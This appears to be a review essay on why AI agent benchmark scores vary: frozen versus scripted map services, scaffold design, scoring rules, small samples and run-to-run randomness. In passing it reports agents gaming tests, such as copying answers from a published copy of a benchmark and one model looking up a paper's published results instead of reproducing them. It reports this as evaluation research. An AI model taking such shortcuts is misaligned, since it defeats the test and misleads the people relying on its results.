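A wrong reply can come from the service or from the request, and testers may disagree about which. *Spatial-Agent* reports a hand analysis of 68 wrong answers on MapEval's tool questions:

| Cause | Wrong answers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The service returned incomplete or poor data | 31 | 45.6 |
| The search results did not match the question | 23 | 33.8 |
| The agent misread what the question was about | 7 | 10.3 |
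| The agent chose wrongly after every step had worked | 7 | 10.3 |

*Spatial-Agent* concludes that the main bottleneck is the outside services. But the annotators wrote the questions from Google's replies, so the services supplied enough data for every answerable question at least once. If an agent got poor data a year later, the map data may have changed, the agent may have sent a slightly different request, or the team's tools may have dropped a field. Blaming the services for the second group of failures is even more doubtful, since a search may return the wrong cafes because the agent worded it badly.

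The labels also come from the team that built the agent, and the 68 cases are only a sample, since even the agent's best version got roughly 79 questions wrong. The analysis does support the narrower conclusion that in about four out of five of these failures, the agent had the wrong facts before it began to reason. To tell whether the agent or a changed service was responsible, the team could resend the annotators' original requests and check whether the replies still contain the answer.

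### A world that changes on schedule

A cache keeps the map fixed, so it can't test whether an agent notices changes. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a service that changes according to a script. It covers 1,376 places in Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore, London, New York and Cape Town, using stored data from Google, and gives agents 31 tools, including ones for maps, weather, local notices and messages. The world stays fixed in 1,088 of the 1,237 tasks. The other 149 repeat some of these tasks with a world that changes while the agent works.

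Nine models from 2026 ran in the same ReAct scaffold, with the same tools and a 200-step limit. They did poorly on the fixed tasks even before anything changed.

| Kind of task (number) | Average of nine models (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a place from a photo and clues (132) | 23.5 | 37.1 |
| Find a place that meets several requirements (171) | 24.1 | 38.0 |
| Judge and plan a journey (175) | 22.0 | 31.4 |
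| Choose a meeting place for a group (176) | 30.8 | 43.8 |
| Plan a trip of several days (150) | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| Choose a place that is safe under current conditions (121) | 12.9 | 19.8 |
| Choose a place using local knowledge (163) | 21.5 | 28.2 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest at identifying places, at finding them, and overall, with an overall score of 27.8%. Zhou and colleagues traced 37.3% of the failures on fixed tasks to claims that the evidence did not support. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the models under test, labeled the failures, though people then checked the labels.

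A changing task starts with the same request and city as its fixed twin. The agent submits a first plan and names a time when it will check again. A virtual clock moves to that time, and scripted events take effect. For example, one restaurant closes for repairs and another opens early for breakfast. The agent has to open the right app to learn this, and then submits a final plan. Because the script does not depend on what the agent does, every model faces the same changes in the same order.

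Zhou and colleagues ran the 149 tasks in two changing versions. One contains only the events that matter to the task, and the other adds unrelated events from the same city, such as a dentist closing for the day.

| Model | Fixed world (%) | Relevant events only (%) | With unrelated events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.2 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
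| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 21.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Average | 19.1 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

Zhou and colleagues tested agents on 1,341 pairings of a model with a task. The agents solved 256 in the fixed world, 76 with relevant events and 53 with unrelated events added. Compared with the fixed world, the average success rate fell by 13.4 and 15.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative falls of 70.3% and 79.3%.

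Some of the fall comes from a stricter scoring rule in the changing world. To pass, the agent must see every relevant event, copy its public notice word for word, and reach the right final answer. The copying requirement lowered scores only slightly. Among runs that saw every relevant event, 43.1% reached the right answer and about 40% also reported the events correctly. But an agent that reached the right answer without seeing every event also failed. On the 23 journey tasks, the final answer is yes or no, and the events leave it unchanged about half the time, so an agent that never checked again could often have been right. The falls therefore overstate how much worse the agents' final decisions became.

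In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues separated noticing a change from dealing with it by putting each relevant notice straight into the prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Average success was 21.9% in the fixed world, 16.3% with the notices supplied, 7.2% when the agents had to find the notices themselves, and 5.4% when unrelated events were mixed in. The largest loss, about 9 points, came from having to find the notices. At that step, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 10.7% to 2.7% and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 22.8% to 14.1%.

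The first loss, from 21.9% to 16.3%, is harder to interpret because a model often solved one version of a task and failed the other. Once the events and notices were added, models failed at least two thirds of the tasks they had solved in the fixed world. More than half of the successes with notices must therefore have come on tasks that the same model had failed in the fixed world. The events usually change the right answer, so the changed task is partly a new problem and may be easier.

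Looking was so hard because agents made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time, according to the search records. After a relevant event, agents asked about something it had affected in only about one run in five. Making more queries did not fix this, because agents that made many queries mostly made them early. Gemini 3.7 Flash made three times as many queries as GPT-5.6 Sol, and both made over 80% of them in the first third.

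### What to freeze

A fully frozen service is the right choice for comparing two models on the same task, because any difference in their scores comes from the models or from chance, and another team can repeat the test later. However, the comparison holds only for unchanging conditions. In *LiveGeo*, Grok 4.5 ranked eighth of nine in the fixed world and second when relevant events occurred, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from joint second to joint last. The fixed scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model for live travel advice.

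A scripted world is the better compromise because it is repeatable and still tests whether agents check again. But *LiveGeo*'s script covers only some of what happens on a live service. Of its 309 relevant events, 188 change what the user or another participant wants, so most of the test is about reading messages, and fewer events concern an out-of-date map. Its tools also return correct data for the current moment, and they don't throttle requests or quietly drop a filter.

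A tester could record those failures from a real service, as Li and colleagues did, and add them to the script to replay at fixed points in a run. Some live testing would still be necessary because recordings go out of date. Every few months, the tester could resend the stored requests and count how many replies had changed. For MapEval, that count would also show how many of the 300 stored answers are still correct.

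## One model, several scores: the effect of the scaffold

Even on a frozen service, two teams can get different scores from the same model because each writes its own scaffold. On the map questions, for example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 25% in one agent and 45% in another.

### Seven scores for GPT-4o-mini

The table below combines two results from Dihan and colleagues (MapEval's own agent and the test with the facts supplied) with five newer results from *Spatial-Agent*. The mean weights the four answerable categories equally and leaves out the 20 unanswerable questions, for which the newer agents have no scores, so MapEval's 23.00% becomes 24.9%.

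| Set-up | Places (%) | Nearby (%) | Routes (%) | Trips (%) | Mean of the four (%) | Right answers of 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facts, no tools | 45.3 | 32.5 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 32.2 | 90 |
| MapEval's ReAct agent | 28.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 43.3 | 24.9 | 68 |
| ReAct agent from 2026 | 60.9 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 25.4 | 33.0 | 90 |
| Reflexion | 65.6 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 34.3 | 38.3 | 104 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 60.9 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 113 |
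| Spatial-Agent | 70.3 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 124 |
| Facts supplied | 46.9 | 63.9 | 57.6 | 40.3 | 52.2 | 148 |

Without facts or tools, the model had to answer from memory. It got 45% of the place questions right, probably because many concern famous sights, and did little better than guessing on the rest.

With MapEval's agent, which gave it five map tools, the model got 22 fewer questions right than when it only had to pick an option. A model that only has to pick an option nearly always does so, while an agent that never submits a readable answer scores zero. The exception was trip questions, where the agent got 29 right instead of 19.

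The ReAct agent from 2026 uses the same model and format as the earlier one, but it got 39 place questions right instead of 18, and 17 trip questions instead of 29. Its total of 90 is the same as the model's score with no tools. "ReAct" names only the pattern of thought, action and observation, and the two teams separately chose the prompt wording, the tools and the step limit. The map data may also have changed in between. Angelidis and colleagues note that the newer paper doesn't detail its test procedure, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

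Reflexion has the agent write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and try again. Any gain in accuracy is fair only if the agent judges its own failures, since an agent that learns from the test program which option was wrong gets a second guess. Plan-and-Solve makes the model write an overall plan before it starts. Spatial-Agent also plans first, but under much stricter rules.

Spatial-Agent still got 24 fewer questions right than the model did when given the facts. It got 15 more right on places and 4 more on trips, but 25 fewer on nearby places and 18 fewer on routes, the two categories where it has to produce or choose from a list.

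A 20-point range among agents is wide enough to reverse the ranking of two models. With the facts supplied, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o-mini by 15 points on MapEval. Yet GPT-4o-mini scored 45.2% in Spatial-Agent, higher than the 42.7% that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored in MapEval's ReAct agent on the same four categories.

### Loops and step limits

One thing a scaffold controls is what happens when an agent gets stuck in a loop, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did on 16 MapEval questions.

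The basic ReAct format doesn't prevent this, because the program carries out whatever call the model writes. The step limit ends the run but doesn't help the agent answer.

The loops had little effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo's score. It got 82 of 300 questions right, none of them in the 16 runs that reached the limit. If the scaffold had told the model to choose an option at that point, and the model had guessed at random, about 4 of the 16 guesses would have been right, raising its score from 27.3% to 28.7%. Even 16 correct guesses would have added only 5.3 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead by almost 37.

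A step limit can also be too low. The Tokyo question about sights within walking distance needs about 15 calls, so an agent that makes one call per turn needs at least 16 turns. Every such run would fail under a limit of ten turns, however good the model. Raising the limit gives stuck agents more time to repeat themselves, so a better fix is for the scaffold to detect repeated calls and tell the model about them. This would raise the score without changing the model.

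### Planning before calling

Chameleon, a 2023 framework, avoids loops by having the model choose a sequence of modules before any of them runs. Each module does one step of the work, such as fetching a route, writing a solution or extracting the final answer. Because the sequence is finite, the agent can't repeat a call forever.

When Dihan and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo in Chameleon, its accuracy with tools rose from 27.33% to 49.33%, or from 82 right answers to 148. Questions about nearby places accounted for 26 of the 66 extra right answers. Turning all 16 stuck runs into right answers would explain less than a quarter of the gain. Dihan and colleagues also credit fewer mistakes in extracting arguments from the question. The new score is higher than the 37.67% that GPT-3.5-Turbo reached with the facts supplied, so Chameleon must have improved something besides the search. One likely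 reason is that Chameleon works out a solution before it extracts an answer, while the supplied-facts prompt asked for the answer first.

An agent that follows a plan fixed in advance can't make another tool call when a result is incomplete. Hasan and colleagues give an example with a question about driving from a hotel in Wellington to a park, then to a university, and back to the hotel. Chameleon planned a single route lookup, which returned only the leg from the hotel to the university. The model then detected that it had no times for the other legs, but the plan contained no further lookup, whereas a ReAct agent could have made another call.

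Hasan and colleagues' MapAgent splits the job between two agents. A planner breaks the question into subgoals and assigns each to a module. All map services form one module, so the planner doesn't have to choose among several similar map tools. A map-tool agent chooses among four tools, which cover trips, routes, nearby places and place details. The trip tool fetches details of the stops and the routes between them, so one call can cover the whole Wellington journey. The map-tool agent can also send several independent requests at once.

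To see which change mattered, Hasan and colleagues removed the parts one at a time:

| Version of the agent | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic Google APIs, one agent | 39.37 |
| Redesigned map tools, one agent | 56.39 |
| Redesigned map tools, planner and map-tool agent | 77.44 |

The new tools added 17 points, and splitting the work between two agents added another 21. The experiment has no version with two agents and the basic APIs, so the 21-point gain may depend on the new tools. The top score is higher than any overall score that Hasan and colleagues report for MapAgent on a full test (the best is 76.24%), so the experiment probably used a selection of questions. The order of the three versions is therefore more reliable than the size of the gains between them.

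Spatial-Agent plans in more detail than either. Suppose a user asks for the driving time from a hotel to the nearest coffee shop. The agent works as follows.

1. The model picks out the things in the question and gives each a type from a list of seven, such as object, network or amount. It also adds things that the question only implies, in this case the road network and a route.
2. It gives each thing a role. Some roles only set the area or the period. The others fix the order of work, so the agent applies conditions such as "nearest" before it measures anything.
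3. It connects the things in a graph that runs from what the user stated to what the user wants to know, mostly by joining ready-made templates for common kinds of question. The graph may not contain a circle, and each step must produce the type of input that the next one needs.
4. The agent turns each step into a tool call, runs the calls in order and gives all the results to the model, which picks an answer.

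This design prevents missing steps and loops but can't prevent bad results. If the search returns the wrong coffee shop, the remaining steps still run. This fits the team's finding that four in five of the errors it analysed began with poor data or mismatched search results.

Removing the templates lowered GPT-4o-mini's mean from 45.2% to 39.3%, a loss of 16 answers, or about half of Spatial-Agent's 34-answer lead over the ReAct agent from the same paper. The other half could come from the rest of the planning or from the tools, which include geometric calculation and trip optimisation. MapEval's agents had neither of these tools, and models given calculators in MapEval improved a great deal.

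The team also trained Qwen-14B, a small downloadable model, on examples of the types, roles and graphs that the scaffold uses. Its score in Spatial-Agent rose from 49.6% to 60.6%. The training in effect moved part of the scaffold's knowledge into the model's weights, so the line between model and scaffold depends partly on where a developer chooses to put that knowledge.

*Spatial-Agent* reports 71.88% for GPT-5, which differs from the average of the model's category scores and probably contains a small error. Weighting the categories by number of questions gives 201 right answers out of 280, or 71.79%, and no whole number of right answers out of 280 or 300 gives 71.88%. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports the unweighted category mean, 45.2%, so the comparable figure for GPT-5 is its unweighted mean, 73.1%. Changing the model therefore added 28 points, while GPT-4o-mini's best and worst agents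 differ by 20 points. The twelve studies that Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed, selected from work up to September 2026, contain no higher score on these questions, though the selection isn't complete.

### Who runs the baselines

The comparisons that favour MapAgent and Spatial-Agent come from the teams that built them. A team usually spends months adjusting its own scaffold and much less time on the baselines, so part of the gap it reports comes from that difference in effort.

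The choice of baseline also affects the size of the reported gain. *Spatial-Agent* reports a 96% relative improvement for GPT-4o-mini, but this compares its mean over four categories with MapEval's 23.00% over all 300 questions. On the same four categories, the improvement is 81% over MapEval's agent and 37% over the ReAct agent that the *Spatial-Agent* team ran itself.

Hasan and colleagues apparently took their ReAct baseline for GPT-3.5-Turbo from MapEval instead of rerunning it. Their Chameleon scores are within a point of MapEval's in the four answerable categories, but 5% instead of 25% on the unanswerable questions. Their table gives MapAgent 66.31% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 70.94% with Qwen2.5-72B, while the text gives roughly 70% and 72%. Given these discrepancies, a gap of a few points between scaffolds in this paper is weak evidence that one is better.

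Both teams used Qwen2.5-72B, so it is a useful check. Its mean over the four answerable categories is 42.2% in the ReAct agent that Hasan and colleagues report, 53.4% in Spatial-Agent and 74.1% in MapAgent. Taken at face value, this 2024 model does slightly better in MapAgent than GPT-5 does in Spatial-Agent. MapAgent may be that much better, but the two teams may also have used different map data or settings. An outside team would have to run both scaffolds to find out.

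### Independent comparisons across scaffolds

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this kind of outside testing on nine other benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They tested nine models in a total of 21,730 agent runs, using one evaluation program that logs every model call.

On a web-browsing test with two purpose-built scaffolds, Claude models did better in BrowserUse, which controls the browser through automation software, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Testing every model only in BrowserUse would therefore have favoured Claude.

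Kapoor and colleagues also wrote one general-purpose scaffold and compared it with scaffolds built for a particular test. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code behind scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software-repair tasks. They describe this as a pattern across three benchmarks, but they had to discard the specialised scaffold for the third, a customer-service test called τ-bench. After paying for the runs, they searched the logs and found that its prompt contained examples taken from the test.

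Kapoor and colleagues found other faults in the logs. They had a language model check 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks against a list of behaviours, and they read a sample themselves.

- In roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had met an obstacle in its surroundings, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, but a score that counts all such runs against the model is probably too low.
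- One test told agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models wrote an explanation of why they had no answer, and the scoring program treated it as a wrong answer.
- In eight cases agents found the correct answer in a published copy of the test instead of solving the task.
- Agents that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may simply leave more room for recovery.

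Two scores for GPT-4o-mini from different years could differ simply because the model or its interface changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that resellers may serve compressed versions under the same name. When OpenAI removed an argument that tells a model where to stop writing, several scaffolds broke for its newer models. Older ReAct programs often rely on that argument to keep the model from inventing the observation.

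Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) returned to CORE-Bench with newer models in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They corrected faulty tasks, removed shortcuts and ended up with 39 tasks, then ran three models in three scaffolds each.

| Model | The maker's own scaffold (%) | OpenCode (%) | CORE-Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 (Claude Code) | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 (Claude Code) | 82.1 | 100.0 |
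| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 (Codex CLI) | 84.6 | 51.3 |

CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst score in the table. With it, Opus 4.6 got a perfect score, while GPT-5.4 solved 20 of 39 tasks, 17 fewer than with Codex. With so few tasks, a gap of two or three could be chance, but a gap of 17 could not. Reasoning settings also varied between some runs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

A model can get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks with each of OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Each scaffold therefore solved six tasks that the other didn't, and only one task went unsolved with both. Choosing the best of the three scaffolds for each task would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a perfect score. That choice requires knowing in advance which scaffold will work, but the result shows that both models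 were able to solve every task.

Nadgir and colleagues read the records to see how the scaffolds produced these differences. CORE-Agent often led models to read an answer off a picture of a graph. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs. Reading the graph worked 93% of the time after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Agents in Codex usually repaired the original program, while those in CORE-Agent more often rewrote it from scratch. Repairs succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. The difference held when the researchers compared only tasks where agents had tried both.

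The result on one task depended on both the model and the scaffold. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't hold it. GPT-5.4 didn't fix the links. It searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in CORE-Agent, but it replaced them and solved the task. In Codex, GPT-5.4 ran the program, fixed a crash and solved the task too. GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent thus came from the broken links, which it tended to handle badly.

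### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also do so much of the work that the model hardly matters. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* with their own test, ComtradeBench. The agent must download trade records from a mock service that sometimes fails, returns duplicates and mixes in summary rows, and then submit a clean set.

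On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The original scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates, dropped summary rows and submitted the result. The scoring program also checked only the form of the submission, so it gave a set of invented records the same score as the correct set, 0.987 out of 1.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the scorer separately, testing seven models on one of the tasks. In the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical files, so they tied under either scorer. When the models had to retry, clean and submit on their own, and the new scorer compared their records with the true ones, four models still scored 1.000. GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. The old scorer would have given Llama's entirely wrong submissions 0.523.

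A score is evidence about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the test is meant to measure. If it doesn't, the tester can let the model make those decisions or report the score as the whole system's. MapEval fails this condition in one respect, because its PlaceSearch tool returns only Google's first match. When several places have similar names, the tool selects one, so the accuracy doesn't measure whether the model could have chosen correctly from a list.

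However, a model that has to do everything itself can fail on mechanical work. Llama 3.3 70B could fetch about 83% of the rows in an intermediate version of the test, but scored zero when it also had to write out all the cleaned records, more because of that extra work than because of poor decisions. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude a task with 750 rows because no model could write that many in one submission. A scaffold should take over such work unless the test is meant to measure it.

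They also ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, using 15 tasks for each pairing. The same model's score changed by up to 0.267, or four tasks, between scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. The differences were not statistically significant. One of the four was a few-shot scaffold, and Kapoor and colleagues had found leaked test examples in that type of scaffold. If the examples were still there, leakage may explain some of the variation.

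### Which question a score answers

One response is to treat each result as a score for the model and scaffold together. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists models with their scaffolds, and Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the two effects can't be cleanly separated. A combined score suits someone choosing a finished system. A traveller who asks a map assistant for directions needs the whole system to work, so a score that removes the benefit of a good planner is no use to them.

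The other response is to give every model the same scaffold. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way on 300 tasks, including office workflows, video and document questions, and consultations with a simulated user. The scaffold had no prompt, branch or retry rule written for a particular model. Ye and colleagues object to tests that bundle the model with a full commercial scaffold, because a good result can't then be credited to the model. Their design also leaves recovery from errors to the model. They made service calls fail at random and checked whether the agent later got a successful reply. This would be a poor test of the model if the scaffold retried every call by itself.

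Comparing models on one fixed scaffold shows only what happens when a developer swaps the model and changes nothing else. On CORE-Bench, the result depends on the scaffold. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 would have beaten GPT-5.4 by 49 points, but with OpenCode, GPT-5.4 would have finished one task ahead. Both comparisons treat the models equally, and neither shows which is better in general. Ye and colleagues drew partly on Claude Code for their scaffold, and two Claude models lead their main results, but they report checking that the scaffold favours no family of models.

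I would trust a ranking from one scaffold more if it held in a second. Testing just two models in two scaffolds can reveal a reversal like the one on CORE-Bench. For the map questions, the most useful missing test is GPT-5 in MapEval's original ReAct agent. *Spatial-Agent* tested GPT-5 only in its own scaffold, so the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 65.2% to GPT-5's 73.1% on the four answerable categories could come from the newer model, the newer scaffold or both.

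## How scoring rules and small samples distort agent accuracy

An agent's score can change with how a scoring program marks each result and how the tester averages the marks. LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, has two published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge: 63.7% and 48.8%. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces the 15-point gap to differences between the evaluation programs. Such programs can differ even more when scoring agents, because a run can end with no answer to mark.

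### Runs that end without an answer

MapEval counts an unfinished run as wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the scoring program for ConditionalQA, a test with questions about policy documents, averages only over questions that have a recorded answer. An agent that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and never finishes the other 20, would score 60% under MapEval's rule and 75% under ConditionalQA's. Giving up on more of the hard questions would raise the second score further.

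*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that an earlier audit found τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports that its model judge also gave points to some empty outputs. The benchmark now sends suspicious scores to a second judge from a different model family and sets a score to zero if that judge finds no support for it.

Counting unfinished runs as wrong is usually fair. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded runs on web tasks, 707 runs went over their step limit, and human annotators had labelled 94% of those as failures (*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). Counting a run as wrong is less fair when the fault lies outside the agent. For this reason, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) excludes runs in which the account ran out of credit or the test machine crashed.

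Unfinished runs probably explain much of GPT-4o-mini's poor result on the map questions, where it scored 23.00% as an agent. MapEval's questions have 4.004 options on average, so random guessing should get at least about 25% of them right, and more if the number of options varies. For example, a question with two options and a question with six average four options, but guessing gets 33% right on average.

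GPT-4o-mini got 69 of the 300 questions right. Guessing would get about 75, give or take 7 or 8, so the overall score alone is weak evidence that the agent did worse than chance. On the 149 questions about nearby places and routes, it got 21 right, where guessing would get about 37. A guesser would do that badly only about once in 1,000 attempts. If the runs that finished on these questions were right at least a quarter of the time, no more than about 84 finished, and at least 65 ended without a usable answer.

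This is an inference. Another possible explanation is that the agent searches too small an area, which would make it undercount the cafes every time and pick a wrong option more often than a guesser would. The step limit is unlikely to be the main cause, since Dihan and colleagues mention at most 16 stopped runs, for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Badly formatted calls and unreadable answers are more likely causes.

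### Options against free answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can answer them by elimination or luck. The table compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with and without the answer options, with the facts supplied in both cases. OpenAI's o3-mini marked the free answers.

| Category (questions) | Multiple choice (%) | Free answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Place information (64) | 73.44 | 43.75 |
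| Nearby places (83) | 73.49 | 43.37 |
| Routing (66) | 75.76 | 69.70 |
| Trips (67) | 49.25 | 67.16 |
| Unanswerable (20) | 40.00 | 55.00 |
| All (300) | 66.33 | 55.33 |

Accuracy on trips probably rose because the model could reason before it answered. Accuracy on places and nearby searches fell by 30 points, which could mean that the answer options had made those questions much easier, or that the grader rejected good answers. For example, a request for restaurants rated above 4.0 near the Louvre has many correct replies, and the stored answer may list only some of them.

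The grader, o3-mini, accepted 11 of Claude's 20 answers to the unanswerable questions (55%), but Dihan and colleagues read the answers themselves and judged about 80% correct. By their count, the grader wrongly rejected about five of the nine answers it marked wrong. Correcting those five raises the overall score only to 57%. But the grader also rejected 125 answers in the other four categories, and if 28 of those (22%) were correct, the free-answer score would equal the multiple-choice score. Dihan and colleagues report no manual check of those categories, so the 11-point gap may be due more to the grader than to the answer format.

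The stored answer can also be wrong, whatever the format. On the MapEval question about an afternoon in New York, the stored answer has the visitor staying in the Metropolitan Museum for an hour after it closes. Only one of the four options avoids this error, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

Simple scoring programs also make errors, and some are much larger. Xiao and Cai examined the scorer for a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. The scorer deletes decimal points before it reads a number, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the stored answer was $259,487. When Xiao and Cai corrected the scorer and rescored the same responses, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

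### What 300 questions can show

Even with perfect marking, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If an agent gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Claude's 64% on 300 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36 / 300} \approx 0.028$. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.4 points, on each side of 64%, from 58.6% to 69.4%.

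The real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but MapEval's 300 questions share 215 texts, so a model that misreads one text may miss several questions. The formula also assumes a random sample of map questions, but 132 of the 700 questions in the full MapEval, which adds 400 about map images, concern Bangladesh. A confidence interval does not correct for this imbalance.

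Accuracy estimates are much less certain for small categories. As an agent, Claude was correct on 11 of the 20 unanswerable questions, or 55%, with an interval from about 34% to 74%.

Comparing two scores needs a different calculation if they come from the same questions. Treating Claude's 66.33% with the facts supplied and its 64.00% with tools as results from two separate samples gives an uncertainty of about 7.6 points on the difference. But most of the uncertainty in each score comes from how hard the questions are, and both conditions had the same questions. McNemar's test removes this by ignoring every question that the model got right both times or wrong both times. Let $b$ be the number of questions it got right only with the facts supplied, and $c$ the number it got right only with tools. If the conditions were equally hard, each of these questions would be as likely to fall in one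 group as in the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

MapEval gives no good evidence that Claude did worse with tools overall. Claude's net loss with tools was seven questions, or 2.3 points. The category scores show that it got at least 25 questions right only with the facts and at least 18 right only with tools, so the test statistic is at most $7^2/43 \approx 1.1$. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. If Claude had instead lost seven questions and gained none, the probability of so lopsided a result would be under 2% on an exact version of the test.

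GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, from 153 correct answers to 69. We don't know how many questions it answered correctly in both conditions, but even if there were none, the test statistic would be $84^2/222 \approx 32$. A value that large would occur by chance less than one time in a million. GPT-4-Turbo had the second-smallest drop, 26 answers, which would be statistically significant unless more than 176 of the 300 questions switched between correct and incorrect. About 147 would switch if its results in the two conditions were completely unrelated, so that drop is almost certainly real as well.

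Claude's largest changes in a single category were a gain of 15 answers on trips and a loss of 15 on nearby places. In the least favourable overlap, chance would produce changes of that size about 5% and 7% of the time, respectively. This is suggestive at most, because two or three of the 55 comparisons (11 models in five categories) would pass a 5% test by luck.

### How to average

Someone who averages the same results differently can reverse the conclusion. Here are four ways to average Claude's scores.

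| Method | Facts supplied (%) | Tools (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 questions count equally | 66.3 | 64.0 | −2.3 |
| The 280 answerable questions count equally | 68.2 | 64.6 | −3.6 |
| All five categories count equally | 62.4 | 63.2 | +0.8 |
| The four answerable categories count equally | 68.0 | 65.2 | −2.7 |

Claude does better with tools only when the five categories are weighted equally. With equal weighting, the 20 unanswerable questions make up a fifth of the score instead of a fifteenth, and each counts as much as four questions about nearby places.

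The averaging method can also change the order of models. With tools, GPT-4o got 48.67% of all questions right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.33%. If the five categories count equally, Gemini leads 47.2% to 44.4%, because it recognised 13 of the 20 unanswerable questions and GPT-4o recognised 3. Counting every question equally is the natural choice if the mix of questions resembles what users ask. Counting categories equally suits a tester who wants to know how many kinds of task an agent can handle, but each category then needs enough questions for a reliable score. A paper that reports one average should also print the category counts so readers can calculate the other.

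### One run hides the others

An agent can get different results on the same question, even with the same data and scaffold. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

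The best and worst scores from ten identical repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, did not remove the variation. Rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and one different token early in a run can lead the agent to a different approach. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run of each system, and differences of that size can be due to chance alone.

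Claude's loss of seven answers could also be due to chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 map questions correctly. The number it gets right would vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 7. Running the same agent twice in the same condition could easily produce a drop as large as Claude's.

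An agent's overall score can stay nearly constant across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1 with the same setup on a programming test, with a mean overall score of 67.28 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. On a single task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although every run began from the same state.

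Two measures describe this spread. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task in $c$ of $m$ runs. If a tester picks $k$ of those runs at random, the probabilities that at least one succeeded and that all succeeded are

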